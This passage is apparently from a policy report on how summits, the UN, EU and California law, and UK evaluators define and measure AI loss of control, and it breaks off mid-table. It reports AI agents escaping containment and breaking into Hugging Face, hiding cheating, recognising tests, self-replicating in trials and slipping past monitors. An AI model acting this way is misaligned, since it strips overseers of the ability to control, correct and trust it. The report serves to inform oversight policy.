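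The Security Council had already discussed AI at formal meetings convened by the UK in July 2023 and the United States in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). At the first, four months before Bletchley, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A United Nations record of a September 2025 debate shows that Bengio told the Council about three kinds of risk: the loss of human control, malicious use, and excessive concentrations of economic, political or military power.

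Bengio later became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. He presented loss of control both in the expert report and at the UN, which helps to explain why governments kept hearing about it after it had disappeared from their summit texts. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, a UN scientific panel concluded in September 2026 that a recent break-in by AI agents gave no assurance that people could reliably control such systems.

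"Human control" already had another meaning at the UN. In 2025 Guterres called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without it, and insisted that decisions on nuclear weapons must rest with people. The concern there is that an army has deliberately given a machine the decision to kill, and the weapon may work exactly as its makers intended. The Seoul ministers were worried about machines that evade their overseers. A diplomat could agree that humans must keep control of AI with one of these concerns in mind and not notice the other.

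### The Security Council session of September 2026

France held the UN Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a high-level meeting for the 23rd. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026). He said there had been a loss of control of certain models that summer, and that they had got into technology companies' information systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Barrot used "loss of control" to describe something that had already happened, whereas the summit texts had treated control problems as a possible future risk.

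Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported that the Council had never before held a meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France had set four questions:

- what risks rapid advances in AI pose to world peace;
- how states and others should respond;
- which diplomatic measures could contain the threats;
- how to evaluate and verify models as fast as companies develop them.

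Bengio, who spoke first, told ambassadors that agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He acknowledged a common suspicion that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the evidence. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them unable to slow down, saying that their own choices had created the race.

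Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named two ways AI could go very badly. The first was that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and the second was that one person, company or country might use AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'* reported his explanation of the first, that AI might develop so fast that people could no longer understand events or intervene. Altman and Bengio were both talking about losing control, but Altman's account is closer to the passive route than to the break-ins Bengio described.

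Dario Amodei of Anthropic divided the danger into misuse, such as terrorists making biological weapons, and loss of control, the same two focus areas the UK had chosen for Bletchley. His proposals were more concrete than anything in the summit texts. He suggested that countries begin with a narrow ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, then build ways to verify what each other's models can do. He also wanted common global standards for testing models for both dangers, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. Amodei said that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026).

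Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim of the attack, was the least worried about powerful AI as such. He told the Council the bigger danger was unequal access to it, between attackers and defenders and between strong countries and the rest. He said Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model during the attack because American ones had more restrictions, and concluded that the world needed more open-source AI. He also complained that news coverage causes needless fear when it describes AI in human terms and illustrates it with science fiction.

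Governments drew different conclusions from the briefings. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and called for international regulation. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the companies that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and promised to raise the subject when the UK leads the G20. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to create new global governance. Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected international control of AI.

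China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and "digital hegemony" and, like Delangue, favoured open-source models. Russia's deputy representative spoke more directly to the session's subject. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, he put human control over AI first among ways to reduce the risks, but wanted each state to decide on such controls for itself. So a speaker could accept loss of control as a serious risk and still oppose common rules about it.

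| Meeting | Phrase used | Place in the text | Commitment tied to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "unintended issues of control" | Alongside misuse, as a source of substantial risks | Identify risks together and develop national policies |
| AI Seoul Summit, ministers, May 2024 | "evade human oversight" | One of two severe risks described under the first theme, safety | Work on risk thresholds, with proposals before the Paris summit |
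| Seoul, companies' promises in AGORA's copy, May 2024 | None; "severe risks" | Throughout, without a definition | Publish thresholds, and stop work on a model if its risks stay above them |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | None; "Trust and Safety" | Second-to-last paragraph | None on control; further work on information integrity and transparency |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | None; "potential security aspects" | Third of seven headings | None on control; a voluntary Trusted AI Commons |
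| UN Security Council, September 2026, from ABC News | "lose control of the future to AI" (Altman) | A main subject of the session | Speakers' own pledges and proposals, such as common testing standards |

### Why the wording changed

Hosts clearly had some influence. The UK co-chaired the Seoul summit six months after hosting its own, and ministers there developed the Bletchley clause further. France and India then co-chaired the Paris summit and India hosted the next, and the texts from both concentrate on access, development and energy. But neither country had objected to the category itself, since ministers from both had agreed to the Seoul statement on evading oversight. France also co-chaired a summit whose statement did not mention loss of control and then called a Security Council session about it 19 months later, and a host's general outlook cannot explain both.

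Another explanation, though a more conjectural one, is that more countries had to agree on the text. Their number rose from 27 in Seoul to 58 in Paris and 87 in New Delhi. Most of the newcomers do not build frontier models and may be more concerned about whether they will have access to AI at all. A larger group also has more members who can object to a sentence. However, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all agreed to the Seoul wording, so countries without a frontier AI company can also take an interest in systems that evade control.

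Rivalry between the two leading AI powers may matter more than the number of signatories. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, but China did not endorse the Seoul ministers' statement and the United States did not endorse the Paris one. The only wording on control that both countries have accepted at these summits is therefore the loose Bletchley clause. This could mean that rivals will agree only to vague language, but four texts are very little evidence, and China may have stayed out of the Seoul statement for reasons unrelated to its wording on control.

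Events are the best-documented influence, because Barrot himself gave the summer's break-ins as the reason for the Council session. Industry warnings also played a part. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reports that French diplomats who wanted a debate on AI's possible "existential threat" pointed out that several heads of AI companies had voiced such fears. The New Delhi declaration came before the break-ins, so it isn't evidence of how governments would word a joint text after them.

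The format of the meeting also mattered. A summit host needs wording that dozens of governments will sign, whereas at the Council France could choose the subject and the speakers, and the United States could take part while rejecting the remedy.

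## How do laws and official risk lists define loss of control?

A government can sign a declaration about "unintended issues of control" without deciding what would count as one. Leaving the term undefined becomes harder once loss of control is a legal category, because someone then has to assess the risk, report incidents or keep a product off the market. These duties need different definitions. To assess a risk in advance, a company needs a description of something that has not happened yet. To report an incident, it needs criteria for recognising and dating the event, and to decide whether to hold back a model, it needs a clear threshold.

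The European Union and California have both written detailed duties for developers of frontier AI, and both treat loss of control as a serious risk. However, a developer might have to report an event to the EU's regulator but not to California's.

### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to show companies how to meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

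The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, lists four risks that every developer of such a model must consider: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Under the chapter's definition, loss of control covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and AI systems that create or improve other AI systems on their own.

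The definition does not require injury or permanent loss of control. Under the Code, difficulty of reversal can contribute to a systemic risk but is not essential. A systemic risk must come from the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A single office agent that ignores its user would probably not meet these conditions.

### How a developer decides whether the risk is acceptable

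For most risks, a developer first investigates whether its model could cause them. But it must include loss of control on its list regardless of how dangerous it thinks the risk is. It then writes scenarios describing how loss of control might occur.

Next, the developer analyses the risk. It gathers outside information, such as research, forecasts and records of past incidents, and tests what the model can do and what it tends to do. Some tests must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour. The developer then works out how harm could occur and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

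To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the developer defines risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For example, a developer might set one tier at a model that can recognise when someone is testing it, and a higher one at a model that can copy itself to an outside server and keep running there. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests have missed something or its safeguards are "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

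The developer may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The report must justify the decision and describe the conditions that would invalidate the justification.

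Developers therefore still choose their own tiers, much as they did under their Seoul commitments, but they must now include loss of control and defend their choices to a regulator. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Office was the only official evaluation body in its sample with the power to act on its findings. The paper also reports that the Office has hired METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, to support its methods for assessing loss-of-control risk.

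Setting the tiers may be the hardest part. Stix and colleagues think researchers still understand too little about how a model's capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. They would start with factors people can decide directly: where to deploy a system, what it can reach from there, and what to permit it to do. The Code mentions similar factors, including access to tools and the level of human oversight, among the sources of risk a developer should consider, but it requires only that the tiers be based on capabilities, which Stix and colleagues consider the least settled factor.

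### What EU developers have to report

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the kind of harm. The clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of secure storage;
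- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

Loss of control is not on this list, so a developer has to report it only if it leads to one of the listed outcomes. Under the second item, a model's escape from its developer's servers could qualify even if nobody is hurt.

Suppose a model disables its monitor during an internal trial, and staff stop it within minutes. The developer may have no deadline for reporting this. If the event could have become a serious incident, the Code counts it as a "near miss", which can oblige the developer to revise its risk report on the model. The AI Office might then learn of the event from the revised report, but later and in less detail than if the developer had reported it directly.

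### The Code's legal force

The Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it still have to comply with the AI Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission describes the Code as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. The Commission says that for companies that sign, it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

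Schwab and colleagues think the Code has limited force. Under the Act, a company is formally presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised European standard, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. The binding duties are in the Act, but the definition of loss of control and the steps for assessing it are in the Code, which companies can decline to sign.

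By September 2026, the European Commission had listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu were not on the list. The safety chapter covers fewer companies than signed it, because it applies only to models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have one.

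The drafters also doubted whether the AI Office had enough staff to enforce these duties. When the Commission published the Code, they called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

### California's "critical safety incidents"

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

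AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, includes four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- there is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model uses deception against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

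The third kind refers to loss of control, but the law doesn't define that term, though it defines twelve others, including "deploy" and "property". A developer can tell whether somebody was injured, but has to judge whether the model was out of control at the time. If a hospital's AI system gave a patient the wrong dose because it misread a chart, most people would call that an error. If the system had also ignored a doctor's attempt to stop it, there would be a much stronger case for calling it loss of control. The law doesn't specify where the line falls between these two cases.

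The fourth kind covers a model that hides what it is doing from its own developer, even if no one is injured. This is close to the active route to loss of control. But the developer need not report such behaviour if it appears in a test designed to bring it out. This exception makes sense, because otherwise a company would have to report its safety research whenever a test brought out this behaviour. It also means a developer could learn from such a test that its model deceives its overseers and have no duty to report the finding as an incident.

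California separately defines the "catastrophic risks" that developers must assess. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several listed things, including "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must therefore assess loss of control in advance, but only when it could lead to harm on that scale.

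Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage such risks. It must cover a model's use inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. By default, developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal risks every three months. A rule that applied only at release would miss the months when a company might already be using its most capable model internally.

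All developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, so the public may learn that incidents occurred but not which models were involved.

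The EU Code and California law would treat some events differently. Suppose a model copies its weights to an outside server without deceiving anyone, and staff delete the copy before it does any harm. Under the EU Code, this could be a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days. It would not meet any of California's four definitions, because nobody was injured, no catastrophic risk materialised and the model did not deceive its developer.

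California added to the law in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills that create a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November his expert group proposed that the state set baseline safety standards and expand incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The proposal would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

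These recommendations are not law. If the legislature adopts them, California will move closer to regulating what a model can do, because a cap on recursive self-improvement would apply before anyone is hurt.

### Other American texts

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

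President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a clause about models that could evade human control, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a far broader definition. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025, and it would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control and other adverse AI incidents.

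Stix and colleagues quote its definition in full. A system would meet the definition if it behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming", breaks rules that people have set, changes its safety constraints without permission, acts outside its intended scope, pursues different goals, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

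The phrase about harm to humanity may apply only to the last item in the definition, in which case a chatbot that answers in French after its user asked for English would meet the definition. It may instead apply to every item, which would limit the definition to extreme cases. The punctuation favours the first reading, but the word "otherwise" gives some support to the second because it suggests that the earlier items were also meant as examples of harmful behaviour.

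A definition this broad causes fewer problems in a bill about evaluation than it would in one about penalties. Officials who study too many kinds of failure waste some effort, but a company fined every time its AI ignored an instruction could hardly operate. Still, an estimate of the likelihood of loss of control would mean little if it combined ignored instructions with resistance to shutdown.

### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

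Most governments have no frontier AI developer at home to regulate. Schwab and colleagues use the term "middle powers" for those with enough economic or diplomatic weight to affect how others use AI. Their August 2026 working paper covers the EU and 19 middle powers, including Australia, Brazil, Kenya and the UK.

The researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and unpassed bills that existed by 30 July 2026. They extracted the provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who had to do what, whether it was binding and which risks it named. They counted a provision as addressing a particular risk only if a specific passage said so. AI tools helped with much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

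The study usually left out rules about AI in general, but it included them if they had a provision on loss of control. The only other risk treated this way was help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The study defined loss of control broadly, to include systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down, systems that resist oversight, and systems that recursively improve themselves.

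The study found only 11 risk-assessment provisions that name loss of control, compared with 21 that name fundamental rights and 21 that name cyber risks. Five of the 11, all from the EU, require an assessment before release. Another four place the duty on a public authority, so officials typically monitor the risk without requiring anything of developers. South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the sample with its own binding, economy-wide duties on developers, and its law does not name loss of control.

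These are counts of provisions, so they do not show how many of the twenty jurisdictions address the risk. At least four address it in prohibitions or similar rules. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales refers to real-time "kill switches" and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions before an AI system takes them. The EU Code tells developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. Schwab and colleagues note that no two of these share a threshold or a trigger.

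New South Wales has the most practical definition. State agencies must use its assessment framework to check whether a system can be shut down without resistance, and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. The framework doesn't bind the companies that build the models. Only four provisions in the study's sample call for testing whether people can stop or override a system, three in New South Wales and one in India.

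The UK made loss of control a summit topic, but it has not placed a binding duty of this kind on developers either. Companies choose which models to submit to AISI for testing, and the institute has no statutory mandate.

Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they built their framework partly from EU law, which makes the EU's rules look more complete. They also excluded military and national security rules, where some governments may have stricter requirements for human control. But neither limitation easily explains the lack of civilian duties on developers outside the EU and South Korea.

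### Preparing for an incident

A definition also affects how officials would respond to an emergency. The UK government commissioned a study from RAND Europe, a research institute, on how to detect a loss-of-control incident, escalate it to the right people and contain it. RAND's definition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, covers situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The word "potentially" is useful because emergency services need to act before a catastrophe happens.

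Existing rules cover these three tasks unevenly. The EU Code addresses detection by requiring developers to keep monitoring their models after release. Elsewhere, often nobody is responsible for detection. Schwab and colleagues found that 56% of the 127 prohibitions they studied specify no way to detect a breach, and the rest mostly rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself.

Escalation depends on reporting duties, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. France and Germany are among the ten, but EU law covers them. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty to report such an incident. Some governments rely on channels built for reporting other problems, such as data breaches or financial crime. If an AI system evaded its operators without leaking personal data or moving money, those channels might not require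 a report, however dangerous the system was.

Containment has the fewest rules. The EU Code asks developers to tell regulators what they have done about an incident and what they recommend the authorities do. California's proposed shutdown order would go further, because officials could act even if the company disagreed. Stix and colleagues want emergency plans that people can carry out quickly and limits that apply from the start, such as giving a system only the permissions its task requires. An agent without access to outside servers is easier to contain than one already using them.

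### Injury or tendency?

The table compares the main definitions by what triggers them and whether anyone has to be harmed.

| Text and status | Trigger | Harm required | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, risk definition; voluntary | People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | None | Assess the risk, and proceed only if it is acceptable |
| EU Code, incident reporting; voluntary | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | A serious breach, but no injury | Report within 5 days |
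| SB 53, catastrophic risk; in force | A model could evade the control of its developer or user | A foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Large developers assess the risk and publish a framework |
| SB 53, loss-of-control incident; in force | "Loss of control", undefined | Death or bodily injury | Report within 15 days |
| SB 53, deception incident; in force | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test for this | None, but catastrophic risk must have materially increased | Report within 15 days |
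| Hawley-Blumenthal bill; proposed | A system departs from instructions, rules, scope or goals, or subverts shutdown | Unclear; possibly harm to humanity | Department of Energy evaluates the likelihood |
| New South Wales framework; mandatory for state agencies | A system resists shutdown, or shows deception, collusion or self-preservation | None | Agencies assess the system |
| RAND Europe's definition; research | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI | Potentially catastrophic consequences | None |

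California's entry is the only one that requires an actual injury, and the only one in which a statute in force uses the words "loss of control" for an event that companies must report. Legislators had a reason to require an injury, since injuries are easy to verify and a company that has to report every odd behaviour may bury the important cases among trivial ones. But if a model had begun to evade its developer, officials would want to know before it hurt anyone, and California would have to rely on the deception clause for that warning.

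Other industries use "loss of control" for events that people often recover from. According to Stix and colleagues, aviation authorities use it for an aircraft that departs from its intended flightpath, and American road safety officials use it for a car that turns away from the path its driver intended. AI regulators could likewise use the term for recoverable events, as the EU's definition already allows.

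Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared California's SB 53 with the EU's AI Act and found that neither combines related incidents that are individually too minor to report. They also found that neither law requires near misses to be reported or provides a way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. If a model evaded its monitors on ten occasions at ten companies and staff stopped it each time, regulators might receive no incident report.

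## What official evidence is there on how likely it is?

Governments cannot estimate the risk of a catastrophic loss of control by counting past cases, as they can for road accidents, because it has never happened. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were far smaller in scale. Officials therefore rely on less direct evidence. They test what AI systems can do, observe how systems behave when they have a chance to deceive or disobey, and ask experts what later systems might do.

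### What tests and experts can show

Capability tests, which record how often a model succeeds at a set task, give the firmest results. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), these tests can establish a lower bound on a system's capabilities, because a success is concrete evidence of what it can do. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with more time or better tools. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the cap on computing power in its tests changed both how capable AI agents appeared and how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

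A recent example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test hacking ability. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the researchers did not plant a way in, so a model had to find its own. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI described the results as a minimum and thought the models could probably do more.

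Hacking is one of the abilities a system might need to escape human control. But Zero Energy tested whether the models could break into a network when given that task, after AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't indicate whether a model would attack anyone on its own initiative.

Behaviour tests address that second question. Researchers put a model in a situation where deception or disobedience would help it, then watch what it does. This only works if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. AISI researchers reported cheating in frontier model evaluations in July 2026. A model may look more capable than it is if it cheats, and better behaved than it is if it recognises the test. *What AI evaluations for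 preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* suggests that misalignment risks may prove impossible to evaluate.

Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so any estimate about future models also needs expert judgement. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) uses such judgement to build scenarios. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce contrasting futures. Scenarios can help a minister prepare for several outcomes, but a coherent scenario is not an estimate of how likely that future is. Expert predictions can also be badly wrong over quite short periods, as AISI's prediction about Zero Energy was.

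### What the International AI Safety Report found

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest official assessment. More than 100 experts guided the 2026 edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. AISI helped run its secretariat, so the two main official sources of evidence are not entirely separate, although the report's independent writers had full discretion over its content.

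The first edition, in January 2025, treated the models themselves as a possible source of danger. A British minister summarised it that year in a statement published by the UK Parliament, saying risks might come from AI models as well as from malicious people using them, and adding that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks.

A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported large gains in capability. AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes the year before. Leading systems had also reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. But they still struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

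The last weakness matters for loss of control because a system trying to evade people for weeks would make mistakes and have to recover from them. That weakness may already have shrunk. According to Engadget, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy in December 2026 lasted about 15 hours, and every run succeeded. This is only one kind of task, but it suggests that a description of AI's limits from February 2026 was out of date by the end of the year.

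Bengio and colleagues also warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models behave differently when they are being tested. This is a problem for governments that were counting on better tests to settle how likely the risk is, since the evidence could become less reliable as the systems become more capable.

One source of disagreement is how quickly AI will improve. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research. People who accept the same findings about current systems can therefore still think loss of control is remote if they expect a plateau, or may think there is little time left if they expect acceleration. The 2026 edition drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers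 more specific scenarios and forecasts, though these cannot remove the uncertainty.

The other is how well safeguards work. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs. It also says that the effectiveness of current measures at preventing harm is often uncertain and varies over time and between applications. So even knowing exactly what a model could do would not show how likely people were to stop it.

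Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they do not say which mistake would be worse.

### What AISI measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised two years of its own tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Some of the tests measured capabilities that a model would need to evade human control, and AISI found that some of these were improving. Models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

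Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Self-replication matters because switching off one server does not stop a system that also runs on others.

The 60% figure comes from simplified tasks that AISI ran in controlled environments, so it is not the chance that a model would escape. AISI wrote that models showed "some of the capabilities required" to replicate across the internet, but a real attempt would have to get through every step. With five independent steps and a 60% chance at each, a model would complete all five about 8% of the time, or more often if it could retry.

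AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating in real-world conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources. It had no evidence yet that models tried to replicate spontaneously. In the terms of the UK's 2023 discussion paper, the tests showed growing capability but not a disposition to use it.

The trend still matters because officials could argue that self-replication was beyond models when they failed almost every test. By the end of 2025, that argument depended on the difference between AISI's simplified tasks and the real internet, which the success rate does not measure. UK minister Kanishka Narayan said in the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the work put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of thinking about AI. That fairly describes the test results,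 but using them to estimate the chance of a real escape requires judgement.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

Less than a year later, AISI directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell discussed recursive self-improvement in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. They wrote that this prospect, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

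They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" these would be adequate for much more capable systems. Overall, they believed that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham quoted both statements to a parliamentary committee the next day.

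Much of the case rests on how far AI companies already use AI to do their research. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports these figures from the letter:

- Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
- More than 90% of Anthropic's research work involved substantial use of AI, but the company had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.
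- An average OpenAI researcher directed almost six eight-hour days' worth of AI agents' work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

The argument holds even if people still do some of the research. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems for some of the checking. An error that those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. In 2023, OpenAI's superalignment team planned to use AI to supervise AI in much this way, and the letter includes evidence that the approach is still unreliable.

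According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a highly critical German commentary on the letter, about 30,000 AI agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged around 100,000 logs of agents' work, and people read about 50 of them. These figures show how much the company depends on automated checks, but they don't prove negligence, because many of the alerts may have been trivial.

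The same commentary reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known rule violations when AISI used it to monitor another model, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. In separate tests, Astra recognised in 85% of runs that evaluators were testing it, even though they had tried to disguise the tests. Good behaviour in those runs would therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

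There are several reasons to be cautious about the letter's conclusion. According to Inc. Russia, the letter acknowledges that shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. The letter also acknowledges that many of its figures come from the developers' internal assessments. The Government Office for Science's 2023 warning about the industry's commercial interests applies to these figures too.

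Independent researchers have found it difficult to check such figures. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND, agreed that AI was already automating significant parts of AI research. But it found no disclosed system that set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. It also described AI's effect on the speed of progress as unclear, because the leading companies do not systematically report how much work they have automated or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. According to ai-monitor, the letter does include an estimate from the testing organisation METR that AI has roughly doubled the speed at which models improve. This is better evidence than a company's own estimate, but it is based on internal data that the public cannot see.

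The letter's evidence is therefore strongest on the state of oversight. AISI has tested monitoring methods itself and has reason to say that nobody has shown they will work on much more capable systems. The evidence on timing is weaker because it depends on private data and on a trend continuing. Even if capabilities outpace oversight, that only makes a catastrophe possible, because a badly supervised system would still need both the disposition and the opportunity to cause one.

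### The October 2026 evidence review

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of the published experiments on loss of control. They concluded that the evidence supports only a judgement of "weakly plausible", although three of the six authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, and might be expected to be sympathetic to the concern.

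They began with eight properties that researchers associate with loss of control, then chose 19 recent studies of those properties. Three of the authors independently rated each study on three questions, and settled differences by majority vote:

- Construct validity: does the experiment really measure the property? A model that repeats a deceptive pattern from its training data may not be pursuing a goal.
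- Content validity: does it cover the whole property? A model that can mislead someone in one conversation may be unable to sustain a deception for weeks.
- External validity: would the result hold in real use?

Uuk and colleagues rated each study on each question as "reasonable", "needs caution" or "insufficient". If a study had even one "insufficient" rating, they called its evidence "speculative". Otherwise, if most of its ratings were "needs caution", they called the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study had found. If most were "reasonable", they called it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Finally, they combined the results for each property.

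| Property | Meaning | Judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
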